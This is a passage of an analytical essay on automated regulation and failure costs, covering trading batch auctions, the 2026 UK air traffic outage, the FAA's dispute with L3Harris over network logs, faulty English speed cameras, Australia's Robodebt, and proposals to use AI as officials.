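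Critics of batch auctions raise several objections. Albert Kyle and Jeongmin Lee argued in 2017 that firms would still race to get the latest information into their orders before each deadline. They proposed letting orders trade gradually instead. Arbitrage also becomes riskier if a firm can buy futures immediately but has to wait for an auction to sell the shares. If only one exchange adopted batch auctions, it might lose orders to competitors that still traded continuously. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020.

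The race also costs investors such as pension funds little on each order. Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could identify the losers of each race as well as the winners. They estimated the cost at about £42 for every £1 million traded, and at about $5 billion a year in total across the world's share markets.

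The case that time priority causes a costly race is strong, but it is less certain that batch auctions would work better on a large exchange. Exchanges also have a conflict of interest, because they sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms that race. Regulators can reject a proposed rule, but they have mostly let exchanges choose between time priority and batch auctions.

### Who paid for the September outage

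Air traffic control has clearer aims, with safety first, but its operator bears little of the cost of disruption. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the failure of September 2026 cost UK organisations about £33 million, and perhaps as much as £42 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Including overseas airlines could raise the total to £76 million. The Centre estimated that NATS, the operator, lost less than £1 million in charges for flights it did not handle.

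Most of the cost fell on airlines because they must refund or rebook passengers and pay for meals and hotels, whoever caused the delay. In Otago Daily Times' *Flight chaos*, Ryanair put its early losses at £3 million for 48,000 passengers, or about £62 each. Passengers probably could not claim compensation for their own losses, because the CAA (2026) considered the outage likely to count as "extraordinary circumstances". The Centre's estimate covers businesses but not passengers. If each of the 450,000 people affected lost only £50 in time and expenses, that would add £22.5 million.

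This division of costs weakens the financial incentive to prevent failures. Suppose such an outage happens once every five years, and extra testing at £2 million a year would prevent it. The testing would be worth having, because it would save UK organisations about £6.6 million a year. But it would save NATS less than £200,000 a year in lost charges, which is less than a tenth of its cost.

In *UK airlines comment & letter to Transport Secretary* (2026), Airlines UK complains that airlines pay for other people's mistakes and asks the government to change this through its planned Civil Aviation Bill. Ryanair has gone to court over the 2023 failure, with reports of its claim ranging from €5.4 million to more than £7 million. According to Travel Extra's *Ryanair and NATS expect legal costs of €3.9m in compensation claim*, the two sides expect to spend €3.9 million on the first phase alone.

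### The case for the operator

As well as lost charges, NATS has to consider safety, which it describes as its primary accountability under its licence. It restricts traffic to keep flights safe. If NATS had to pay for every cancelled flight, its managers might hesitate to impose restrictions, or might lift them too soon. This pressure would be weaker if an outside body decided any penalty afterwards, based on whether NATS could have avoided the fault.

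NATS also has resilience duties under British regulations on essential services, and the CAA can act if NATS breaches its licence. Its performance targets carry financial consequences. Its managers also come under pressure after a public failure. After the September outage, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, summoned the NATS chief executive, Martin Rolfe, and Ryanair called for his resignation.

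The controllers' union, Prospect, accuses the airlines of having campaigned to cut air traffic control funding to protect their profits. Airlines fund NATS through its charges, which the CAA limits, so they want low charges as well as few failures. If the CAA let NATS raise its charges to cover compensation to airlines, the airlines would be paying their own compensation. A penalty would affect NATS's incentives only if it came out of the owners' profits.

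Those owners include pension funds, the government, and airlines such as British Airways and easyJet. NATS paid them £175 million in dividends in 2025, and Rolfe defended the payments in November, according to the Financial Times' *UK air traffic chief stands by dividends amid outage backlash* (2026). The dividends indicate the owners could have afforded a penalty the size of the September losses. They don't prove NATS spent too little on its systems, because more spending might not have exposed a fault that depended on a single millisecond.

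Leaving some of the cost with airlines also gives them more reason to prepare for disruption than they would have if NATS paid the whole bill. Airlines decide how many spare crews and aircraft to keep and how quickly to rebook passengers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre recommended that the industry plan for several hours of reduced capacity and for disruption that lasts much longer than the outage.

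### A second review

Who should pay was already unsettled in 2023. Under the first review's terms of reference, FlightGlobal reported, the panel had to set out how Britain and other countries divide these risks and costs. In July 2025 the government said it would change the law when Parliament had time, and that the CAA's next review of NATS's charges would address some of the panel's recommendations. Airlines were still making the same complaint by September 2026.

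The CAA's new review is due to finish by 8 March 2027. According to TimesLIVE's *UK to probe air traffic control glitch that grounded thousands of flights* (2026), it will consider NATS's explanation, the effect on consumers, the plans for replacing old systems and how well earlier recommendations were followed. That list doesn't explicitly include who should bear the cost. Alexander told Parliament that she did not believe the failure was unavoidable, but the review has not yet tested that view.

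The CAA is independent of NATS, but it also has to examine some of its own work. If it was too generous when it closed the recommendation on airspace capacity in June, it will have to criticise its own decision.

### A dispute over logs

America has been slower to agree on the facts of its ground stop of 13 November 2026. On 2 December, transportation secretary Sean Duffy told senators that the contractor L3Harris had refused to hand over its network logs, the automatic records of what the equipment did. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* (2026). L3Harris replied that FAA staff had been reviewing all the logs at its headquarters since 14 November. Both statements could be true if the company let officials read the logs but not copy them. But an agency that can read the evidence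 only at its contractor's office cannot easily check the contractor's account.

The companies also disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says years of testing failed to reveal. The routers came from Cisco and from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco's analysis found that L3Harris had put Juniper routers with a certain broadcasting feature at the edge of the network, though they were better suited to the centre. Cisco also blamed L3Harris for detecting the trouble late. HPE told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it.

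Each company puts the main responsibility elsewhere. Duffy agrees with Cisco that the routers can work together if set up properly, but he also has an interest in the answer, because the FAA helps test new equipment and was supposed to supervise the contractor. He admitted that this oversight had been inadequate. He asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris and the FAA's supervision of it, and said the FAA would hire another company to monitor the network.

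The FAA already knew that the network's monitoring could fail. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted the same network, and the FAA found that a system meant to alert engineers to overloaded routers had failed. The agency has paid the two companies more than $7 billion since 2002, including $950 million that L3Harris billed in the 2026 fiscal year. An alternative network may be several years away, so the FAA cannot credibly threaten to replace L3Harris soon.

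Travellers have little prospect of getting their money back from the government. In The New Republic's *FAA Chief Blows Off Responsibility for Grounded Flight Losses*, Representative Hillary Scholten put their losses from grounded flights at $2 billion and asked FAA head Bryan Bedford where they should send their receipts. He told her to send them to Congress, and said he would keep asking it for money to repair the system. Officials say the disruption affected 1.5 million passengers, so the average loss would be about $1,300, which seems high given that some passengers were only delayed.

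### Modernisation without a joint schedule

Two months before the ground stop, Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the first phase of the FAA's modernisation programme had 11,389 separate project schedules and no integrated one. An integrated schedule links tasks that depend on one another, so if one crew has to test a fibre-optic line before another installs a router, a delay to the test automatically moves the installation. GAO also found that the FAA had planned several projects at the same sites, generally without arranging them to reduce the effect on controllers.

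An integrated schedule could have required a successful test of the main fibre-optic line before the router was installed, but we cannot tell from GAO's audit whether better scheduling would have prevented the failure in Arkansas.

The FAA also lacked a reliable estimate of the programme's full cost. Its officials gave GAO cost figures for each part of the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind them. The figures left out the government's own costs, most of the first phase's operating costs and the whole second phase. Without a sound estimate, Congress can't easily tell whether a rise in cost is justified or the result of bad management. The Transportation Department partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to produce a reliable estimate and an integrated schedule. According to Travel Noire, the administration is asking for $50.1 billion on top of the $12.5 billion that Congress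 has already provided.

### When a trading firm pays first

A trading firm that makes a mistake usually loses its own money within minutes, before any court or regulator gets involved. Knight Capital lost $460 million in 2012, needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a rival the next year. A trading firm also has to answer for its mistakes. American brokers must keep records of their orders and give them to the SEC promptly when it asks, so a broker could not refuse by claiming to own the logs.

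Other investors can lose too, because a faulty program moves prices for everyone. Exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices, but this protects only some people. After the Flash Crash of 2010, they cancelled only trades priced at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not. After Knight's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six shares, so most of the firm's losses stood, as did most of the bad prices other people had paid.

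Cancelling more trades would harm other traders. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 in a crash and sells them at $30 as the price recovers. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold shares she does not own. If she has to buy them back at $40, she loses $10,000. Traders who fear this will be less willing to buy during the next crash, when buyers are scarcest.

Trading firms have a stronger financial incentive than air traffic control providers to prevent faults in their own systems, because a firm that makes a mistake bears much of the loss. NATS bore less than 3 per cent of the combined British cost of its outage. The incentive in trading is still imperfect, since Knight did not check its other systems properly after a smaller loss in 2011, and a firm with $300 million of capital can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. The incentive is also much weaker for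 failures between systems. In the Flash Crash, firms avoided losses by withdrawing, and the losses fell on investors who sold at absurd prices because those buyers were gone.

Air traffic control could move closer to the trading model if NATS's owners had to pay for avoidable outages, but the penalties would need a limit. When a trading firm collapses, its customers can send their orders to another firm the same day. Airlines have no alternative to NATS for guiding their aircraft through British airspace, so any penalty has to leave it with enough money to keep operating and repair the system that failed.

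## Whether the lessons carry over to other regulation of people

Governments regulate far more than junctions and share prices, and much of that work is slow and expensive. Someone impressed by the record of traffic and trading might argue as follows:

1. Machines coordinate traffic and markets on a large scale, and their failures are tolerable.
2. They can do so because certain conditions hold in those fields.
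3. Other regulation of people, such as enforcing speed limits or checking welfare claims, meets the same conditions.
4. Governments can therefore delegate that regulation to machines too.

According to Cristianini and Scantamburlo, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in an influential 2013 essay that feedback could regulate society better than top-down law enforcement. His example was ride-hailing apps such as Uber, where passengers rate drivers and those with poor ratings are removed. He called for a clear intended outcome, real-time measurement of whether the rules achieve it, and adjustment of the rules in response. He also called for periodic checks that the algorithms themselves were correct.

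This standard is attractive because many laws stay in force for years without anyone measuring their effect. But passengers can only rate what they notice, such as a dirty car. They can't report worn brakes or missing insurance, so an inspector would still have to check the brakes. A low rating may also reflect a passenger's prejudice.

### Testing the first two premises

The first premise is true of a narrower kind of delegation than the conclusion requires. Human controllers still make most air traffic decisions, most trading programs don't regulate anyone, and the automatic limits on trading mostly apply to everyone alike. We can therefore learn little from this record about machines that judge what a particular person did.

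The second premise needs a list of conditions. Six are plausible, but traffic and trading themselves meet them only in part.

| Condition | Where it holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed and measurable goal | Keeping aircraft apart | Signals that could count either vehicles or people; traders who want opposite prices |
| Fast feedback | A queue that grows at a badly timed light | The old defect in NATS's flight data system |
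| A safe state | Flashing lights at a junction | Aircraft already in the air; a firm left holding unwanted shares |
| Errors that people can reverse | A cancelled trade | A collision; bad trades that exchanges let stand |
| Independent investigation | The CAA panel's review of the 2023 failure | The FAA's dispute with L3Harris over its logs |
| Little need to judge individuals | A red light, which applies to whoever arrives | Spoofing, where guilt depends on what a trader intended |

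So the conditions cannot all be necessary. A field that lacks one can sometimes compensate. Nobody can undo a collision, for example, so air traffic control leaves most decisions to people. Two fields are also too few to show that the conditions are sufficient. Engineers have had a century to learn from faulty traffic signals, and a new field without that experience could meet all six conditions and still fail.

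### Cameras that enforced the wrong limit

Speed enforcement is harder to automate where the limit changes with the traffic, as it does on some English motorways. It should otherwise be one of the easiest kinds of regulation to automate, because a camera can measure speed and the limit is the same for every driver. On these motorways, one system changes the electronic signs and a separate one, HADECS3X, runs the cameras. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* reports that the cameras needed about 17.33 seconds to adopt a new limit, so they could briefly be using a different limit from the one on the signs.

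In an example from Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), the signs change from 40 to 50 miles an hour and a driver speeds up to 50, but the camera still applies the limit of 40. With a delay of 17.33 seconds, a car at 50 miles an hour covers nearly 390 metres, so an innocent driver could be well past the sign when the camera flashes. Jervis's *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (2026) notes that speeding drivers may also have escaped punishment just after a limit dropped.

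The errors were rare. In December 2025 the transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that the cameras had wrongly activated about 2,650 times since 2021, out of some 6 million activations, or about one in 2,260. Not every activation led to a penalty.

Feedback on the camera fault was very slow. Anyone can see the queue at a badly timed traffic light, but most drivers cannot disprove a wrongful fine. According to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026), the fault was discovered because a motorist had dashcam footage, and the official review accepted that it might otherwise have stayed hidden. On 25 January 2025, police told National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the roads, about a possible problem. The company did not stop sending the cameras' variable-limit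 data to the police until 17 October. At the average rate of the previous years, the cameras would have made about 480 more errors in that time.

A small number of errors also undermined many sound cases. Police chiefs told forces to cancel prosecutions in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of people had speed awareness courses cancelled, and thousands of penalties and prosecutions were dropped. A court that learns of false readings has reason to doubt every reading from the same equipment, whereas a traffic light that wastes one driver's time does not make the next driver's green invalid.

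Ministers knew in October that the problem was national but did not tell the public until December. Lightwood said they had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, or change how people drove, before a solution was ready. The safety concern was genuine, but the two-month delay left people who had already paid a wrongful fine with no reason to challenge it.

The promised solution was never fully in place. In October 2026, Ames complained in a critical blog, *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026), that ministers still could not say when it would be. The next month, the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, a status that makes their data easier to use as evidence in court. Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026) reports that testing had found a further possible fault. National Highways put the probability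 of the circumstances behind it at no more than 0.1 per cent and had no evidence that it had affected enforcement, but ministers said they would not accept even a "hypothetical risk" of wrongful prosecution.

Speed enforcement has a reasonably safe state, since the signs can keep working while patrols and other cameras take over. Its errors are only partly reversible. The government promised to refund fines and remove penalty points, but a driver may also have paid more for insurance. The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped* reports that people might be able to claim for such losses if they could prove them.

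The investigation could also have been more independent. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* states that Tracey Westall, who led the investigation, was a non-executive director of the department. She still found ten missed opportunities to respond sooner.

Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports a case in Ireland similar to England's, in which faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. Unlike a police officer who misreads a single speed, a faulty camera may repeat its mistake until somebody checks it.

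### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme was much less suitable for automation and did far more harm. It began in 2015 and searched for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they failed to report earnings. The software was simple and used no machine learning. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income that recipients had to report every fortnight.

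Tax records showed what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year, so the department spread the total evenly:

averaged income = annual income / 26

If a recipient did not supply better evidence, the department could use this figure to work out a debt:

debt = fortnights on benefit × (benefit paid − benefit due at the averaged income)

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (These rates are simplified.) A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives the full $550 each time. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. Her tax record shows $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been due

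550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $125

so the formula produces a debt of

13 × (550 − 125) = $5,525

She owes nothing. But someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed for 13 of them and hid the income would owe $5,525, and the two people's tax records would be identical. An official who sees only the annual total may have reason to investigate, but cannot tell from it whether someone owes money.

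Officials had previously followed up many such mismatches themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence, sometimes payslips that were five years old. The department went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* reports that by November 2019 the government had claimed $1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each.

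In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. A royal commission is Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the report describes a scheme known from the start to be inconsistent with social security law. A clerk using the same formula would have produced the same false debts, but automation let the department send them to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it.

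The scheme lacked several of the six conditions. Its goal, the amount of money recovered, was measurable, but it counted a false debt as a success if someone paid it. Entitlement depended on what each person had earned in each fortnight, so the department could not avoid judging individuals. The department could have used an obvious safe state, claiming nothing until an official had confirmed the debt, but it did not.

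Independent checks existed but did not stop the scheme. Tribunal members rejected averaged debts in individual cases from early on. Those decisions were mostly unpublished, and the department continued the scheme without appealing, so no higher court ruled on the method. The department conceded a test case in the Federal Court only in November 2019. The law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Commission also strongly criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies meant to protect the public.

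Repaying the money took years and could not undo the rest of the harm. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide. A first court settlement gave certain victims interest on their money in 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Their lawyers appealed after more evidence emerged, and the government agreed to a second settlement of $548.5 million. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, with $475 million going to victims as compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

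Even then, victims had to register by 6 March 2026 to be paid, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). AAP puts the scheme's total public cost at more than $2.4 billion, well above the sum the government had claimed.

### Software with people behind it

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), the legal scholar Tim Wu expected hybrid systems, in which software handles routine cases and people decide the hard ones. His main example was online speech, where platforms already divided the work of removing posts this way. Software is faster and cheaper than courts, but people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if somebody has heard them and given reasons.

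English speed enforcement already officially combined automated cameras with human judgment. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), says that police examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute. But the police relied on the company's data, so they had no independent way to find out that the camera had applied the wrong limit until the motorist's dashcam provided one.

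A hybrid also has to identify the hard cases. A false speeding record looked just like a sound one, so nothing marked it as a case for an expert. Regulators can partly solve this by checking a random sample of cases that look easy. With one error in 2,260 activations, a sample of about 6,800, or about five a day over four years, would have had a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Each check would have had to compare the camera's record with a separate record of the sign, because the photograph itself showed nothing wrong. Far fewer checks would have been needed if they had covered only activations just after a change of limit.

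Wu's division of labour therefore looks sound if the people involved have their own evidence and enough time to use it. Otherwise, a hybrid system has the weakness that Ben Green found in policies on human oversight, where the promise of a human check makes a flawed system easier to accept.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

Karen Yeung and the philosopher John Danaher would object to some automated regulation even if engineers fixed every error, because they think people are owed more than a correct result.

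Yeung worries about systems that steer people by continually adjusting what each of them sees. Everyone can read a speed limit and argue that it is too low, but if software shows each person different choices, people may not notice that they are being steered or be able to compare their choices with other people's. She also objects to decisions made without human involvement, because the person affected loses the chance to explain their circumstances to someone who can respond.

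Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) concerns the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning whether people have good reason to accept the authority behind them. He argued that legitimacy requires people to be able to take part in public decision-making and understand it, and that complex algorithms threaten both, even when they produce better results than officials would. He doubted that people could fully solve this problem by resisting such systems or by finding ways to live with them, such as making them easier to understand.

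One reply is that few people understand tax law or how a central bank sets interest rates, yet they accept both because elected politicians gave tax authorities and central banks their powers and can change them. Applied strictly, Danaher's standard might condemn much of modern government. It is more convincing as a matter of degree. A person whom the state accuses of owing $5,000 needs a hearing, but hardly anyone needs one about a red light, which makes everybody wait the same short time.

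Robodebt also shows that an understandable formula is not enough. The formula only required dividing by 26, but early letters did not clearly explain that the department would average people's income. To contest a debt, people needed to know how the department had calculated it, and they needed someone with the power to cancel it.

### What to compare machines with

Human regulators are also slow, biased and inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

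Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello (2021) found similar evidence on speeding in tickets from the Florida Highway Patrol, whose officers often recorded a lower speed than they had measured, to spare a driver a larger fine. Officers did this less often for minority drivers than for white ones, and the researchers estimated that 42 per cent of officers discriminated. A camera records the measured speed for every driver. Cameras can still be unfair, for instance if a city puts most of them in poor districts, but the public can see where they are more easily than it can see an officer's motives.

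People may also hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged machines more harshly for making mistakes or causing harm. British ministers seem to have applied a stricter standard when they refused to accept even a hypothetical risk of wrongful prosecution, since no police force could prosecute anyone if it had to rule out that risk.

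A fair comparison would give the automated system and the human office the same cases under the same law. It would count the guilty people each one misses and the innocent people it harms, and measure the errors that remain after appeals. It would also compare the software with a well-run human office as well as the existing one, because the money for the software could instead pay for more staff.

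The comparison must also account for volume. If officials review 20,000 files a year and wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the people in them, while a program reviews 20,000 a week and wrongly accuses 1 per cent, the program wrongly accuses about five times as many people a year.

| | Reviews per year | Wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Program | 1,040,000 | 10,400 |

The program is ten times as accurate per case, yet it wrongly accuses five times as many people. It would also find many more real overpayments, and a government might reasonably think that worthwhile. But a government hoping to save on staff would need five times as much capacity to hear appeals from innocent people.

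### Regulating people and machines together

Tsvetkova and colleagues are interested in what happens when many people and machines share a system, more than in whether a person or a machine is better at one task. They want designers to train machines separately to deal with people and with other machines, because a program that works well with one may work badly with the other. For example, a driverless car trained only among human drivers may cause jams among other driverless cars. They also recommend building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one is less likely to spread.

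The main advice for governments is to protect diversity, because similar machines can all fail together. Policymakers are also advised to demand systems that can adapt and recover, and to plan for how machines will change people. For instance, handing care work to robots may reduce caregivers' empathy.

Wikipedia shows how this can work. Its bots regulate people by finding and undoing vandalism. They are open-source, and the community must approve and register them. When the main anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went down, human editors and other tools that work in different ways still removed the vandalism, though more slowly than usual. Wikipedia also meets most of the six conditions. Vandalism is usually easy to recognise, the page history is public, and an editor can restore a wrongly deleted sentence in seconds.

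Reddit's moderators have had a more mixed experience with Automod, a bot they rely on for routine work. It doesn't necessarily reduce their workload, because they have to keep updating its rules as users change their behaviour, and they have to correspond with many people it has wrongly banned.

The advice on diversity is harder to follow in government. If two welfare offices used different programs, they might unfairly give different benefits to people with the same income. Diversity is better used for checking. One program could calculate every debt by the same legal rule, and a second, built by other people and using payslips instead of tax totals, could check the results for discrepancies before anyone received a debt letter.

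### Proposals to use AI as an official

Some recent proposals would give AI a role in allocating public money or deciding disputes. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a "minister" and said it would gradually take over decisions on public contracts, to remove corruption from them. A program has the advantage of having no family or friends to favour. But people still have to decide how to weigh price against quality, and it may take years to learn whether a contractor built a good road. The government gave few details of how people would supervise the system. A corrupt official who could alter the criteria or the data might be able to steer contracts without bribing anyone else.

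The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft decision before it becomes final. The parties' consent answers part of Danaher's objection. Feedback is weaker, because no later event reveals who should have won. The designers can test whether the system agrees with experienced arbitrators, but this would not expose mistakes that those arbitrators also tend to make. Courts overturn arbitration decisions only on narrow grounds, so the reviewer needs to read the parties' documents as well as the draft.

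A third plan looks more like Robodebt. In January 2026, Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse, and patients can appeal. But the companies earn a share of the savings from refusals, so a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges can count as a success, as a false debt did in Australia. Some errors will also be hard to reverse, because a later payment cannot undo months of pain. Medicare could test the arrangement by asking doctors with no stake in the savings to review a random sample of refusals, including those that patients never appealed.
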